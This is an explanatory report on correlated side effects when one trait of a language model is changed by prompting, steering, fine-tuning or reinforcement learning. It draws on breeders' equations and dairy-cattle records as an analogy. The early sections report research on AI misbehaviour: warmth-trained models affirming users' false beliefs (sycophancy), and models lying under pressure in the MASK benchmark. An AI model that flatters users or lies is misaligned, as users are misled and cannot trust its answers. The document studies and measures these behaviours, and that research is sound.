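# Correlated side effects of changing one behavioral trait in a language model

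## Traits, interventions and side effects in a language model

Training a chatbot to sound warmer can also make it agree with more of its users' false beliefs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five language models this way, and the warm versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

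Warmth is the target trait in this case, the tendency that someone set out to change. The extra agreement with falsehoods is a side effect, a change in any other trait. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite texts to change chosen attributes, such as reading difficulty, and found that even these small editorial requests shifted other attributes too. Better prompts and further training helped to varying degrees, but side effects remained a problem. These results cast doubt on the assumption that style and substance are separate, which Ibrahim and colleagues point out developers have tended to make when adjusting a model's manner.

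### How a model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to "your" and "that". The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next position, repeating these steps until the answer ends.

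Because of the draw, the same question can produce different answers on different occasions. A trait is therefore a tendency across many answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define it in two steps. A trait score s(x, a) attaches a number to one prompt x with one answer a, for instance 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not. The trait level is the average score over all prompts and answers, each weighted by its probability under the model:

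T = Σ Pr(x, a) · s(x, a)

A model that flatters in 30% of its answers has a flattery level of 0.3. Anything that makes flattering answers more likely raises the level, whether or not anyone intended it.

The model turns incoming text into output probabilities through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. For each token it carries a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer takes this vector, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back in, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in the same textbook's chapter on transformers, the standard design for language models. The running sum is called the residual stream. The numbers the layers compute are called activations, and they differ for every text. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they stay the same across conversations unless someone trains the model further.

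Training sets the weights in stages. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and afterwards it continues text without really answering anybody. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows such a model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then continues into a jumble of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through later stages of training, gives Bush's name and dates in two sentences and stops. Most of what users would call a chatbot's character comes from these later stages.

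### Four ways to push a trait

Suppose a user writes in a panic about a presentation the next day. Lambert gives two example replies, a blunt one that begins "You'll be fine" and a warmer one that begins "That sounds really stressful". A developer who wants more replies like the second has four tools.

Prompting takes the fewest resources of these interventions. The developer writes an instruction into the system prompt, a text that precedes whatever the user types, or adds a few warm sample answers there for the model to imitate. This changes the context, and therefore the activations, but not the weights, so the effect lasts as long as the text remains in the context.

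Steering acts on the activations directly. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reserves the word for vectors that researchers inject into the residual stream while the model runs, though some writers use it for any kind of instruction. A common recipe, described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), starts from two groups of examples, such as warm answers and blunt ones. Researchers average each group's activations at a chosen layer and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, d. As the model writes, they add a multiple of d at each position, so the state h becomes h + αd, and the remaining layers process the altered state. The result depends heavily on the strength α, and a fixed value often works poorly across varied questions. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the model's original behavior returns when researchers stop adding the vector.

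Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer collects prompts together with the answers the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make each successive token of those answers more probable. The collection can be small. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used 50 sample answers per trait in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. The new behavior then appears in later conversations without a reminder in the prompt, and it persists until someone trains the model again.

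Reinforcement learning changes the weights just as durably, but it trains the model on answers the model writes itself. A scoring rule rates several answers to each question, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Soubki and colleagues used 16 arithmetic questions per update, with eight answers to each, and rewarded only correct results. Where no rule can check an answer, the score may come from a model trained on human preferences, or from a rating of the target trait itself, as in Hunter and colleagues' experiments. According to Lambert, fine-tuning pulls the model toward particular tokens, while reinforcement learning from human feedback works on whole responses and also shows the model which responses to avoid.

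### Traits that are easy to confuse

Six other traits matter as much as warmth. The sample answers below all concern Australia, whose capital is Canberra.

| Trait | What it measures | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the model's belief matches the facts | "The capital is Canberra." |
| Honesty | Whether the model's statement matches its belief | "The capital is Melbourne," from a model that gives this answer however anyone asks |
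| Confidence | How certain the model is or sounds | "I am 95% sure it is Canberra." |
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches the actual rate of being right | "I am 70% sure it is Canberra," from a model that is right in 70% of such cases |
| Sycophancy | Agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment | "You're right, it is Sydney!", to a user who has just said so |
| Refusal | Whether the model declines a request | "I can't help with that," to a request for a forged Australian passport |

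*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a falsehood, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. The test asks the model about the same matter both neutrally and in a prompt that creates a reason to lie. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. The Melbourne answer in the table is false but matches the model's belief, so it is inaccurate but not dishonest.

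Accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Using a factual quiz to measure honesty would therefore have made the models trained with more computing look more honest. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures don't describe current systems.

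The word "confidence" covers several things. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probability a model assigns to its answer tokens (internal confidence) from the certainty it puts into words (stated confidence), and both from behavior such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly calibrated on another. Their definition of calibration, which applies to any of them, is that a fraction p of the answers given with confidence p should be right.

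A model that answers 100 questions, gives its confidence as 60% each time and gets 60 right is perfectly calibrated. If training then makes it sound more assured, so that it gives its confidence as 90% for the same 100 answers, it is still right 60 times, but its stated confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points. A user who judges answers by how confident they sound will trust the 40 wrong ones more than before.

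Sycophantic answers are often inaccurate, but counting errors cannot identify them, since a model may never have learned the capital of Australia, for example. The test is whether the answer changes when the user's stated opinion does. Refusals can distort an honesty score. Ren and colleagues record evasive replies separately from lies, and their summary score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that merely declined more questions would score as more honest.

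### How researchers score a trait

Asking a model about itself is a poor way to measure its traits, and researchers do better to score its behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave the models a questionnaire about their own habits and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09 across five traits.

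Multiple-choice questions give the cleanest numbers because no one has to interpret the answers. Soubki and colleagues measure sycophancy with 512 arithmetic problems, each asked twice, with the user hinting at a different wrong option each time. The score is how much more often the model picks the first wrong option when the user hints at it than when the user hints at the other. If the model picks option B in 50% of answers when the hint is B and in 10% when the hint is C, the score is 0.40. The subtraction removes ordinary arithmetic errors. However, the measure is narrow and may be a poor guide to flattery in a long conversation.

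A log-probability margin can reveal changes too small to alter the model's answer. Jurafsky and Martin classify a sentence as positive or negative by comparing the probabilities of those two words as the next token, and the same comparison works for a correct option and a flattering one. The margin is log P(correct) − log P(flattering). Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of the correct option from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of the flattering one from 0.1 to 0.4. A model that always outputs its most likely token still gives the correct answer, but the margin has dropped from 2.2 to 0.4. Users don't see the margin, so a change in it may not matter to them.

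Traits such as warmth or spitefulness in free text have no answer key, so researchers usually use a second language model as a judge. For each of 24 traits, Hunter and colleagues discarded answers that offered no evidence about the trait and had one judge model rate the rest from 0 to 100. They then converted each rating s to log-odds, the logarithm of q/(1 − q) with q = (s + 0.5)/101. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 0.40 and a rise from 89 to 99 counts as 2.14. This keeps a strong trait from seeming impossible to change just because its rating is already near the maximum.

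### When one judge scores both traits

A judge model can make an intervention appear to have a side effect that it doesn't have. Suppose the judge gives polished answers extra points on every desirable trait. If an answer has true amounts a and b of two traits and an amount L of polish, the judge scores the traits as a + L and b + L. When a, b and L are independent and have equal variance, the true traits are uncorrelated, but their scores have a correlation of 0.5. An intervention that raises only a and L will then appear to have raised b.

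Researchers who study exam marking call it halo when a general impression influences separate sub-scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judge models compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real, since a good answer is often good in several respects, but correlations this high leave little room for the criteria to measure different things.

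One remedy is to have the judge score each criterion in a separate call, the default in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that separate calls halved the halo effect in essay marking, and found no credible evidence that judge models show more of it than trained human markers. Adding more judges helps only where their biases differ. In Contreras's study, a three-model panel's verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters, and agreement among the judges would not have revealed a bias that all three shared.

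Severity is a smaller worry. If the same judge marks everything ten points too low before and after the intervention, the error cancels in the subtraction. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) warn in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing the judge can change a score even when the answers stay the same. Among the judges that Sunkavalli tested, a change of version shifted marks by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Halo does not cancel in this way, because it depends on features of the answers that the intervention may alter.

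Hunter and colleagues also scored every reference answer on all the other traits and replaced questions that measured two traits at once. This addresses overlap among the questions but does less to correct for the judge's tendencies, which persist across questions. A reported side effect is better supported when at least one of the two traits has a measure that needs no judge, such as a multiple-choice rate.

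### The question

When someone pushes trait A by a given amount, how far does trait B move, in which direction, and could anyone have known that beforehand? Hunter and colleagues express the first two parts as a difference:

S(A → B) = level of B after the push on A − level of B before it

Dividing the scores for B by B's typical spread across prompts puts movements in different traits in the same unit. The size of a push on A is the movement it causes in A, S(A → A). If A rises by 2 units and B falls by 0.5, the side effect is −0.25 per unit of push. A push on B might affect A quite differently from how a push on A affects B, so 24 traits give 552 ordered pairs to measure.

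The third part requires a forecast made without seeing the result for that pair. A fair test compares such forecasts with the measured movements over many pairs. Animal and plant breeders have faced the same problem for a century, when selecting on one character changes others, and they have an equation for it.

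## How breeders predict changes in traits they did not select

Breeders who want heavier chickens let only the heaviest birds reproduce. The next generation usually comes out heavier than the last, but lighter than the parents the breeders chose. Some of those parents owed their weight to good feed or to luck, which they can't pass on. A short formula, the breeder's equation, allows for this shortfall:

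R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. The response, R, is the average of their offspring minus that same population average. The heritability, h², is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the predicted response is R = h²S. If the parents exceed the population average by 10 units and h² is 0.5, the offspring should exceed it by 5. According to the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, elements of the equation appear in Pearson's writings of 1903, and Lush popularized it in 1937.

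An animal passes on only part of its phenotype, which is its measured value for a trait. Breeders call this part the breeding value, and it is the sum of the average effects of the animal's genes. The rest comes from the environment and from particular combinations of genes, which sexual reproduction breaks up. Heritability is the variance of breeding values divided by the variance of phenotypes. Offspring receive, on average, the mean of their parents' breeding values, so the response to selection equals the mean breeding value of the chosen parents, measured from the population average.

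The square root of heritability, h, is the correlation between phenotype and breeding value, so it measures how well a breeder can judge an animal's genes by looking at the animal.

Breeders often divide S by the trait's phenotypic standard deviation, σ_P (its typical spread across the population), to get the selection intensity, i. The breeder's equation becomes R = i h² σ_P. For any trait with a bell-shaped distribution, breeding from the top 5% gives an intensity of 2.06, and breeding from the top 25% gives 1.27.

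### From one trait to another

When breeders select on trait X and ignore trait Y, the offspring will differ in Y only if parents with high breeding values for X also tend to have unusually high or low breeding values for Y. The genetic correlation, r_A, measures that tendency on a scale from −1 to 1.

The forecast for Y, called the correlated response, takes two steps, which Walsh (2023) sets out in *Selection on Multiple Traits*. The first is to find how much Y's breeding value changes, on average, for each unit of X's breeding value. This slope is r_A σ_AY / σ_AX, where σ_AX and σ_AY are the standard deviations of the two breeding values. The second is to multiply the slope by the response in X, which is i h_X σ_AX. The σ_AX cancels, and since σ_AY equals h_Y σ_PY, the result is

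CR_Y = i h_X h_Y r_A σ_PY

The table gives values for an example adapted from Walsh. Both traits have a phenotypic standard deviation of 10, and the chosen parents exceed the population by 10 units in X.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| i | Selection intensity on X | 10 / 10 = 1 |
| h_X | Square root of X's heritability | √0.5 = 0.71 |
| h_Y | Square root of Y's heritability | √0.3 = 0.55 |
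| r_A | Genetic correlation between X and Y | +0.6, 0 or −0.6 |
| σ_PY | Phenotypic standard deviation of Y | 10 |

X rises by 5 units in every case. Y rises by about 2.3 units if the genetic correlation is +0.6, does not change if it is 0, and falls by about 2.3 units if it is −0.6.

The product h_X h_Y r_A, which breeders call the co-heritability, takes the place in this formula that h² has in the breeder's equation. It can exceed the heritability of Y, in which case selecting on X improves Y faster than selecting on Y itself with the same intensity. The School of Environment and Rural Science's lecture notes *Genetic Correlation Genotype by Environment Interaction* give an example about salmon. If weight has a heritability of 0.09, length has a heritability of 0.16, and the genetic correlation between them is 0.95, selecting the longest fish increases weight 27% faster than selecting the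 heaviest. If the genetic correlation is only 0.15, selecting on length increases weight a fifth as fast as selecting on weight does.

### Why the visible correlation is not enough

The phenotypic correlation, which is measured from both traits in the same animals, can give a wrong prediction for the unselected trait. Suppose this correlation is 0.3. Parents that exceed the population by 10 units in X will then exceed it by about 3 units in Y, since the two traits have the same spread. With a heritability of 0.3 for Y, the breeder's equation predicts a change of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units in Y. Walsh warns against this calculation. The parents' advantage in Y may come entirely from effects that they don't pass on to their offspring.

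The visible covariance is a sum of a genetic and an environmental covariance. (Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Covariances add up in this way and correlations do not.) Here the visible covariance is 0.3 × 10 × 10 = 30, and very different pairs of numbers add up to 30:

| Genetic correlation | Genetic covariance | Environmental covariance | Visible covariance | Change in Y |
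|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 23.2 | 6.8 | 30 | +2.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −23.2 | 53.2 | 30 | −2.3 |

A breeder who plotted the two traits against each other would see the same scatter of points in all three populations. In the third, good conditions raise both traits together so strongly that they hide a genetic trade-off. This requires an environmental correlation of 0.90, which is high but possible.

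The visible (phenotypic) correlation gives some information about the genetic one. If it had been 0.5, a genetic correlation of −0.6 would have been impossible, because the environmental correlation would have to exceed 1. Walsh also notes that the two correlations often have the same sign and similar size in practice, and that the genetic correlation largely determines the visible one when both traits are highly heritable. A breeder with no other information might therefore reasonably start from the visible correlation, but shouldn't rely on it heavily.

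Breeders estimate the genetic part by measuring X in parents and Y in their offspring. The covariance between these measurements is half the genetic covariance. In the example with r_A = +0.6, each extra unit of X in one parent would go with about 0.12 extra units of Y in its offspring. The method works because parents and offspring share genes, but it assumes that they don't share the conditions that affect the traits.

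### The equation for many traits

With more than two traits, breeders put the genetic variances and covariances in a table called the G matrix. Each trait has a row and a column. The variances of the breeding values lie on the diagonal, and each other cell holds the genetic covariance between two traits. The forecast for all the traits together is

Δz = Gβ

where Δz lists the changes in the trait averages from one generation to the next. The selection gradient, β, lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly. More exactly, β_X is the change in relative fitness, meaning an individual's number of offspring compared with the average, for one extra unit of X when all the other traits in the analysis stay the same.

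Russell Lande published this equation in 1979, in a paper on the evolution of brain and body size. Those traits were a natural choice because selecting on either one changes the other in laboratory animals (Grabowski 2016). Lande and Arnold's *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983) adapted the method to wild populations, where no breeder sets a cutoff and fitness varies by degrees. Rogers (2023) derives the equation in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character* and lists some of its later uses, which include treating one character as separate traits in males and females, at different ages, or in different environments.

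For the two-trait example, the genetic variance is 0.5 × 100 = 50 for X and 0.3 × 100 = 30 for Y, and the covariance is 23.2. Selection acts only on X, so β_Y is 0, and β_X is the selection differential divided by the phenotypic variance, 10 / 100 = 0.1. The equation then gives

ΔX = 50 × 0.1 + 23.2 × 0 = 5

ΔY = 23.2 × 0.1 + 30 × 0 = 2.3

These match the earlier results. The matrix form is more useful when selection acts on several traits at once, because it separates selection's direct effect on a trait from its indirect effects through other traits.

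Forecasting each trait separately can be badly wrong when traits are correlated. Walsh gives the example of a crop whose selected parents differ from the population average by −10 units in oil, +10 in protein and +100 in yield. Applying the breeder's equation to each trait separately gives predicted changes of −4.5, +2.7 and +35.3. The matrix calculation, which includes the correlations, gives −13.6, +12.3 and +65.1. It also shows that selection acted directly against protein, and that the parents' average protein was higher only because protein is correlated with the other traits.

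LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives an example from nature, in which researchers measured 634 medium ground finches in the Galápagos in 1976 and only 15% survived to 1977. Survivors had longer bills than average, although the selection gradient for bill length was slightly negative (−0.144), meaning that selection on length itself if anything favored shorter bills. Selection favored heavy birds with deep bills, and bill length has genetic correlations of 0.95 with weight and 0.90 with bill depth. The average bill length rose from 10.63 millimeters to 10.95 in the next generation.

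### Combinations with little variance

A population can have plenty of genetic variance in each trait but very little in some combination of them. When X and Y have a genetic correlation of +0.6, few animals have high breeding values for X and low ones for Y. Breeders who want that combination have few parents to choose from, so progress is slow.

The eigenvectors of G are combinations of traits, ranging from the one with the most genetic variance to the one with the least, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. In the example the eigenvalues are about 65 and 15. A selection gradient of length 0.1 moves the population by 6.5 units if it points along the first eigenvector, which raises both traits, but by only 1.5 units if it points along the second, which raises Y and lowers X. If the gradient points between the two, the response lies closer to the first eigenvector than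 the gradient does.

With a genetic correlation of exactly 1, a population cannot respond to some combinations of selection. The covariance is then 38.7. Suppose breeders select for higher X with a gradient of 0.1 and for lower Y with a gradient of −0.129. Selection on X alone would raise X by 5 units, and selection on Y alone would lower Y by 3.9. But selection against Y also lowers X by 5 units, and selection for X also raises Y by 3.9, so neither trait changes. Breeders can weight several traits in a selection index to avoid unwanted changes, but the weighting cannot create genetic variance that the population lacks.

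In *Visualizing Genetic Constraints*, Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues (2013) reserve the term "genetic constraint" for combinations of traits with no genetic variance, but they also study combinations with very little. Both are difficult to identify from data because the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are often ragged and may reflect only noise in the estimate of G. Gaydos and colleagues therefore look within the low-variance group for simple combinations that a biologist can interpret.

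### Pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium

A genetic correlation can arise in two ways. In pleiotropy, one gene affects both traits, for instance because it makes an enzyme that acts in two tissues. In linkage disequilibrium, each gene affects only one trait, but the variant that raises X and the variant that raises Y occur together more often than they would by chance.

Genes that lie close together on a chromosome often show this pattern because offspring tend to inherit them as a block. Mate choice can also cause it. LibreTexts describes females that prefer long-tailed males. Their offspring inherit genes for long tails from the father and genes for the preference from the mother, so the two sets of genes become correlated even if they lie on different chromosomes.

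The source of the correlation doesn't affect the forecast for the first generation of selection. It matters in later generations because of recombination, the reshuffling of chromosomes when an animal makes eggs or sperm. Let r be the chance that recombination separates two genes in one generation. Under random mating, linkage disequilibrium shrinks by the fraction r every generation if nothing renews it. After five generations, only about 3% of the association is left for genes on different chromosomes (r = 0.5), compared with 95% for close neighbors with r = 0.01. Recombination can't break up a correlation caused by pleiotropy, because the same gene affects both traits.

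The difference shows up in a backcross, where breeders mate a hybrid with one of its pure parent lines. *A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* shows that if a different gene controls each trait, the genetic correlation is 1 − 2r, or the negative of that if the genes act in opposite directions. Its magnitude is 0.8 when r = 0.1 and zero when the genes are on different chromosomes. If one gene controls both traits, the correlation is 1 or −1.

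Chebib and Guillaume (2021), in *Pleiotropy or linkage*, simulated 50,000 generations of selection that strongly favored a positive correlation between two traits. Each population had either 120 pleiotropic genes, which each affected both traits, or 120 pairs of genes, with each gene in a pair affecting one trait. When mutations were rare and had large effects, the pleiotropic genes sustained a genetic correlation of 0.61, while the pairs sustained only 0.03, even when recombination never separated the members of a pair. One mutation in a pleiotropic gene can change both traits in the favored way, but a pair needs two separate mutations. When mutations were 100 times as frequent and had small effects, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.43 for pleiotropic genes and 0.42 for pairs. Chebib and Guillaume consider rare mutations of large effect more realistic, and conclude that a strong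 and lasting genetic correlation more likely reflects pleiotropy than linkage.

### When one trait causes the other

Pleiotropy takes two forms. In vertical pleiotropy, a gene changes one trait, and that trait changes another. *HOPS*, a study of human genetic variants, gives the example of LDL cholesterol and coronary artery disease. LDL cholesterol probably causes the disease, so any variant that raises LDL cholesterol should also raise the risk of disease. In horizontal pleiotropy, a gene affects each trait separately, and neither trait affects the other.

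The G matrix doesn't show whether trait X causes trait Y or particular genes link the two. Breeders can forecast one generation of change without knowing this, but they need to know it to change X without changing Y. If X causes Y, every gene that raises X will also change Y, so the breeder has to interrupt the causal path or offset its effect. If particular genes link the traits, the breeder can look for other genes that raise X alone.

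A causal link between two traits should appear whatever disturbs the first trait, while a horizontal link, in which a gene affects each trait separately, should appear only with certain genes. The 2020 yeast study *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* tested for both by measuring the shapes of hundreds of thousands of cells. Cells within a clone have the same genes, so traits that vary together among them must be connected by something other than genetic differences. Among the gene variants that affected two traits, many followed these built-in relationships and many others changed them.

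Some apparent pleiotropy is spurious. *Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders*, a 2024 review, uses this category for links that come from misclassified traits, flawed study designs or strong linkage disequilibrium. For example, if a doctor confuses two diagnoses, one gene can seem to affect both disorders. Similarly, two traits of a chatbot can seem to change together because of a halo effect, in which a judge model's impression of one trait influences its score for the other.

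### What has to hold for the forecasts to work

The theory makes predictions that experiments can test. G is symmetric, meaning that the covariance of X with Y equals the covariance of Y with X. From this, Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, derive that the first-generation change in Y from selecting on X should equal the change in X from selecting on Y, when both are measured in standard deviations per unit of selection intensity. Each change should also be the same size whether breeders select upward or downward.

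This symmetry holds per unit of selection, but not necessarily per unit of change in the target trait. In the example, selecting on X at an intensity of 1 raises X by 5 units and Y by 2.3. Selecting on Y at the same intensity raises Y by 3 units and X by 2.3. The side effects are equal, but dividing each by the change in its target trait gives 0.46 and 0.77. An experimenter who compares these ratios could therefore find an asymmetry that the theory predicts.

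A second claim is that G stays roughly constant for as long as the forecast runs. If it does, five generations of the same selection should raise X by 25 units and Y by 11.6. But selection changes how common gene variants are, and those frequencies determine the covariance. A pleiotropic gene contributes 2q(1 − q) times the product of its effects on the two traits to the covariance, where q is the frequency of one of its two variants. Once one variant has replaced the other in every animal, the contribution is zero.

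Bohren and colleagues used a computer to follow this process over nine generations. In one of their models, one gene raised both traits and had a larger effect on trait 1. Another gene raised one trait while lowering the other and had a larger effect on trait 2. At the start their contributions canceled, so the genetic covariance was zero and the predicted correlated response was also zero. Selection on trait 1 used up the variation in the first gene faster than in the second, which left a negative covariance, and trait 2 fell by 0.46 standard deviations. Selection on trait 2 used up the variation in the second gene faster, and trait 1 rose by 0.46 standard deviations. Even a precise initial estimate of G could not have revealed this, because it contains only the sum of the genes' contributions.

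Changes in traits that depend on very many genes of small effect can be predicted more reliably, because no single gene's frequency has to change much. Even for these traits, according to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, one generation of selection creates linkage disequilibrium that reduces heritability, though breeders can correct for this. The chapter treats the breeder's equation as a short-term tool. The equation also requires the relation between parents' and offspring's trait values to be linear, which a single gene of large effect can prevent.

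Finally, the forecast has to include all the selection that takes place. In one example in the chapter, five parents average 7 units above the population in a trait with a heritability of 0.3, so the forecast gain is 2.1 units. But the most extreme parents have the fewest offspring, and weighting each parent by its number of offspring reduces the selection differential to 4.7 and the forecast to 1.4. An unmeasured trait can cause a larger error, because Δz = Gβ covers only the traits in the analysis (Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows, 2014). Selection on a correlated trait outside the analysis can even reverse the response.

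Because the covariance can change in ways that can't be predicted from its initial size, Bohren and colleagues recommended re-estimating the genetic quantities every generation. They expected forecasts of correlated responses to be much less reliable than forecasts for the selected trait, and thought that symmetry in an experiment would be "perhaps more surprising than asymmetry."

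## What breeding records show

Breeders have selected farm animals for so many generations that their records can test the equations. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, drew on more than 100 references about broiler chickens, pigs and dairy cattle. They concluded that animals from populations selected for high production seem more at risk of behavioral, physiological and immunological problems. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock*, describe similar trade-offs and find that they are often more pronounced on intensive farms. A review of harmful side effects can't show how often selection causes none, but Rauw and colleagues do include experiments that found no side effects.

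The pig experiments gave mixed results. In one, 29.5% of boars from a line selected for lean growth had weak forelegs, compared with 18.4% of unselected boars, and the difference was smaller in females. In another, five generations of selection for faster or slower growth had no significant effect on front-leg soundness. Side effects also depended on the exact trait selected. Selecting pigs for lean growth did not significantly affect their reproduction, but selecting them for lean growth per unit of food, or for eating less, reduced the size and weight of their litters.

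### Milk and fertility in dairy cattle

American Holstein cows gave 6,309 kilograms of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 in 2004, a rise of 79%. By 2004 they also took about 30 days longer to conceive. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) describes both trends as almost straight lines.

Changes in feeding or herd management might also have lowered fertility, but an experiment at the University of Minnesota makes them unlikely to be the main cause. From 1964 onward, the university kept one line of Holsteins unselected and selected another for milk under the same management. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line, while in the other, yield rose and fertility fell, as they did nationally.

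The formula for a correlated response gives an estimate to compare with those 30 days. US breeders measure fertility as daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of nonpregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. VanRaden and Seykora (2003), in *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit*, put its genetic correlation with milk yield at −0.35. The genetic values that parents pass on have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points for pregnancy rate and 377 kilograms for milk. An extra 1,000 kilograms of milk should therefore lower the pregnancy rate by 0.35 × 1.4 × 1,000 / 377 = 1.3 points. VanRaden and Seykora count one point as about four days, so the formula gives 5.2 extra days per 1,000 kilograms and 26 days for the whole rise in milk.

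That result is closer to 30 than the method justifies. The correlation was estimated at the end of the period, so nobody could have used it to make a forecast in 1964. The calculation also assumes that selection produced all of the extra milk and that breeders selected only for milk. The correlation is also uncertain. VanRaden and Seykora put the correlation between pregnancy rate and protein yield at −0.34, but *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a 2014 US estimate of only −0.18. If the correlation with milk were weaker in the same proportion, the formula would give 14 days.

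Selection experiments are a stricter test because they include unselected cows for comparison. Rauw and colleagues list three that recorded days from calving to conception. The forecasts below use the same 5.2 days per 1,000 kilograms, although VanRaden and Seykora's figures are for Holsteins and may not apply to Jerseys.

| Experiment | Extra milk in the selected line | Forecast delay | Observed delay |
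|---|---|---|---|
| Holsteins, 16 years, 625 observations | 2,217 kg | 12 days | No significant difference in trend |
| Holsteins, 20 years, 20 cows | 3,902 kg | 20 days | 143 days |
| Jerseys, 17 years, 1,056 observations | 1,066 kg | 6 days | 11 days |

The 143-day figure is imprecise because it comes from only ten cows in each line. It also depends on farmers' decisions, since they may wait longer before inseminating a high-yielding cow or allow her more attempts, which lengthens the interval even if her biology is unchanged. A fourth experiment counted inseminations instead and found no significant difference (1.9 per cow in the selected line and 1.8 in the control line). Published genetic correlations between milk yield and days to conception range widely, from 0.15 to 0.68, but all are positive, so breeders could have relied on the direction of the side effect but not on its size.

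Pregnancy rate has a heritability of only 0.04, but its co-heritability with milk yield explains why it fell so far. Co-heritability is the product of the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities and their genetic correlation. Milk yield has a heritability of 0.30, so the co-heritability is 0.55 × 0.20 × (−0.35) = −0.038. If breeders chose cows on the cows' own records, selection for milk yield would lower pregnancy rate almost as fast as equally intense selection for pregnancy rate would raise it.

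### Why milk and fertility are linked

One explanation is that milk production takes energy away from reproduction. In early lactation, high-yielding cows use more energy than they eat and draw on their body reserves. The deficit may disturb the hormones that control ovulation, and in one study cows first ovulated about ten days after the deficit peaked. If so, high milk production would itself impair reproduction, and better feeding might prevent this. But in the 20-cow experiment, the two lines ovulated at nearly the same time, after 31 and 29 days. The selected cows took 66 days to show signs of heat, compared with 43 for the other line. The researchers suggested that high production suppressed the behavior farmers use to time insemination.

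To explain the decline in fertility, Ma and colleagues compared 45,878 genetic markers in unselected and modern Holsteins and estimated that selection had affected about 40% of the genome. Across the genome, the markers' effects on milk yield and pregnancy rate had a correlation of −0.27. The correlation was −0.30 in selected regions that contained or lay near known fertility genes and −0.21 in the other selected regions. Ma and colleagues conclude that the decline came partly from pleiotropy and partly from "hitchhiking", in which harmful fertility variants spread because they lie close to variants that raise milk yield. The evidence that hitchhiking contributed separately is fairly weak, because the correlations differ only modestly and one marker can reflect the effects of two neighboring genes, which would look the same as pleiotropy.

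After 40 years, selection had not eliminated any variant. This may help explain why the decline stayed so steady, since a genetic covariance changes most when variants approach extinction. Opposing goals can slow a variant's spread. For example, one variant of the gene *DGAT1* raises fat yield but lowers milk and protein yield. Its frequency rose from 7% to 29% in the first 20 years of selection, then changed little as breeders sought more of all three.

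The link between milk and fertility has exceptions. Ma and colleagues studied 160 daughters of one bull that combined high milk production with a high pregnancy rate and few calving problems.

### Adding fertility to the breeding goal

US breeders rank bulls and cows with a selection index, a weighted sum of the genetic values for several traits. Milk had 52% of the weight in 1971 (Guinan, 2021, *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle*). The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) first included pregnancy rate in its main index in 2003, with a weight of 7%.

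By then the genetic decline in Holstein fertility had already stopped. VanRaden and Seykora date the change to 1995 and attribute much of it to an indirect measure, productive life, which USDA had added in 1994. Productive life is the length of time a cow stays in the herd, and it has a genetic correlation of 0.59 with pregnancy rate. Cows that fail to conceive tend to leave the herd early, so selecting for longer productive life also favored fertile cows. Among recent bulls, the index that breeders used just before 2003 had a correlation of 0.00 with pregnancy rate, so selecting on it should have left fertility roughly unchanged.

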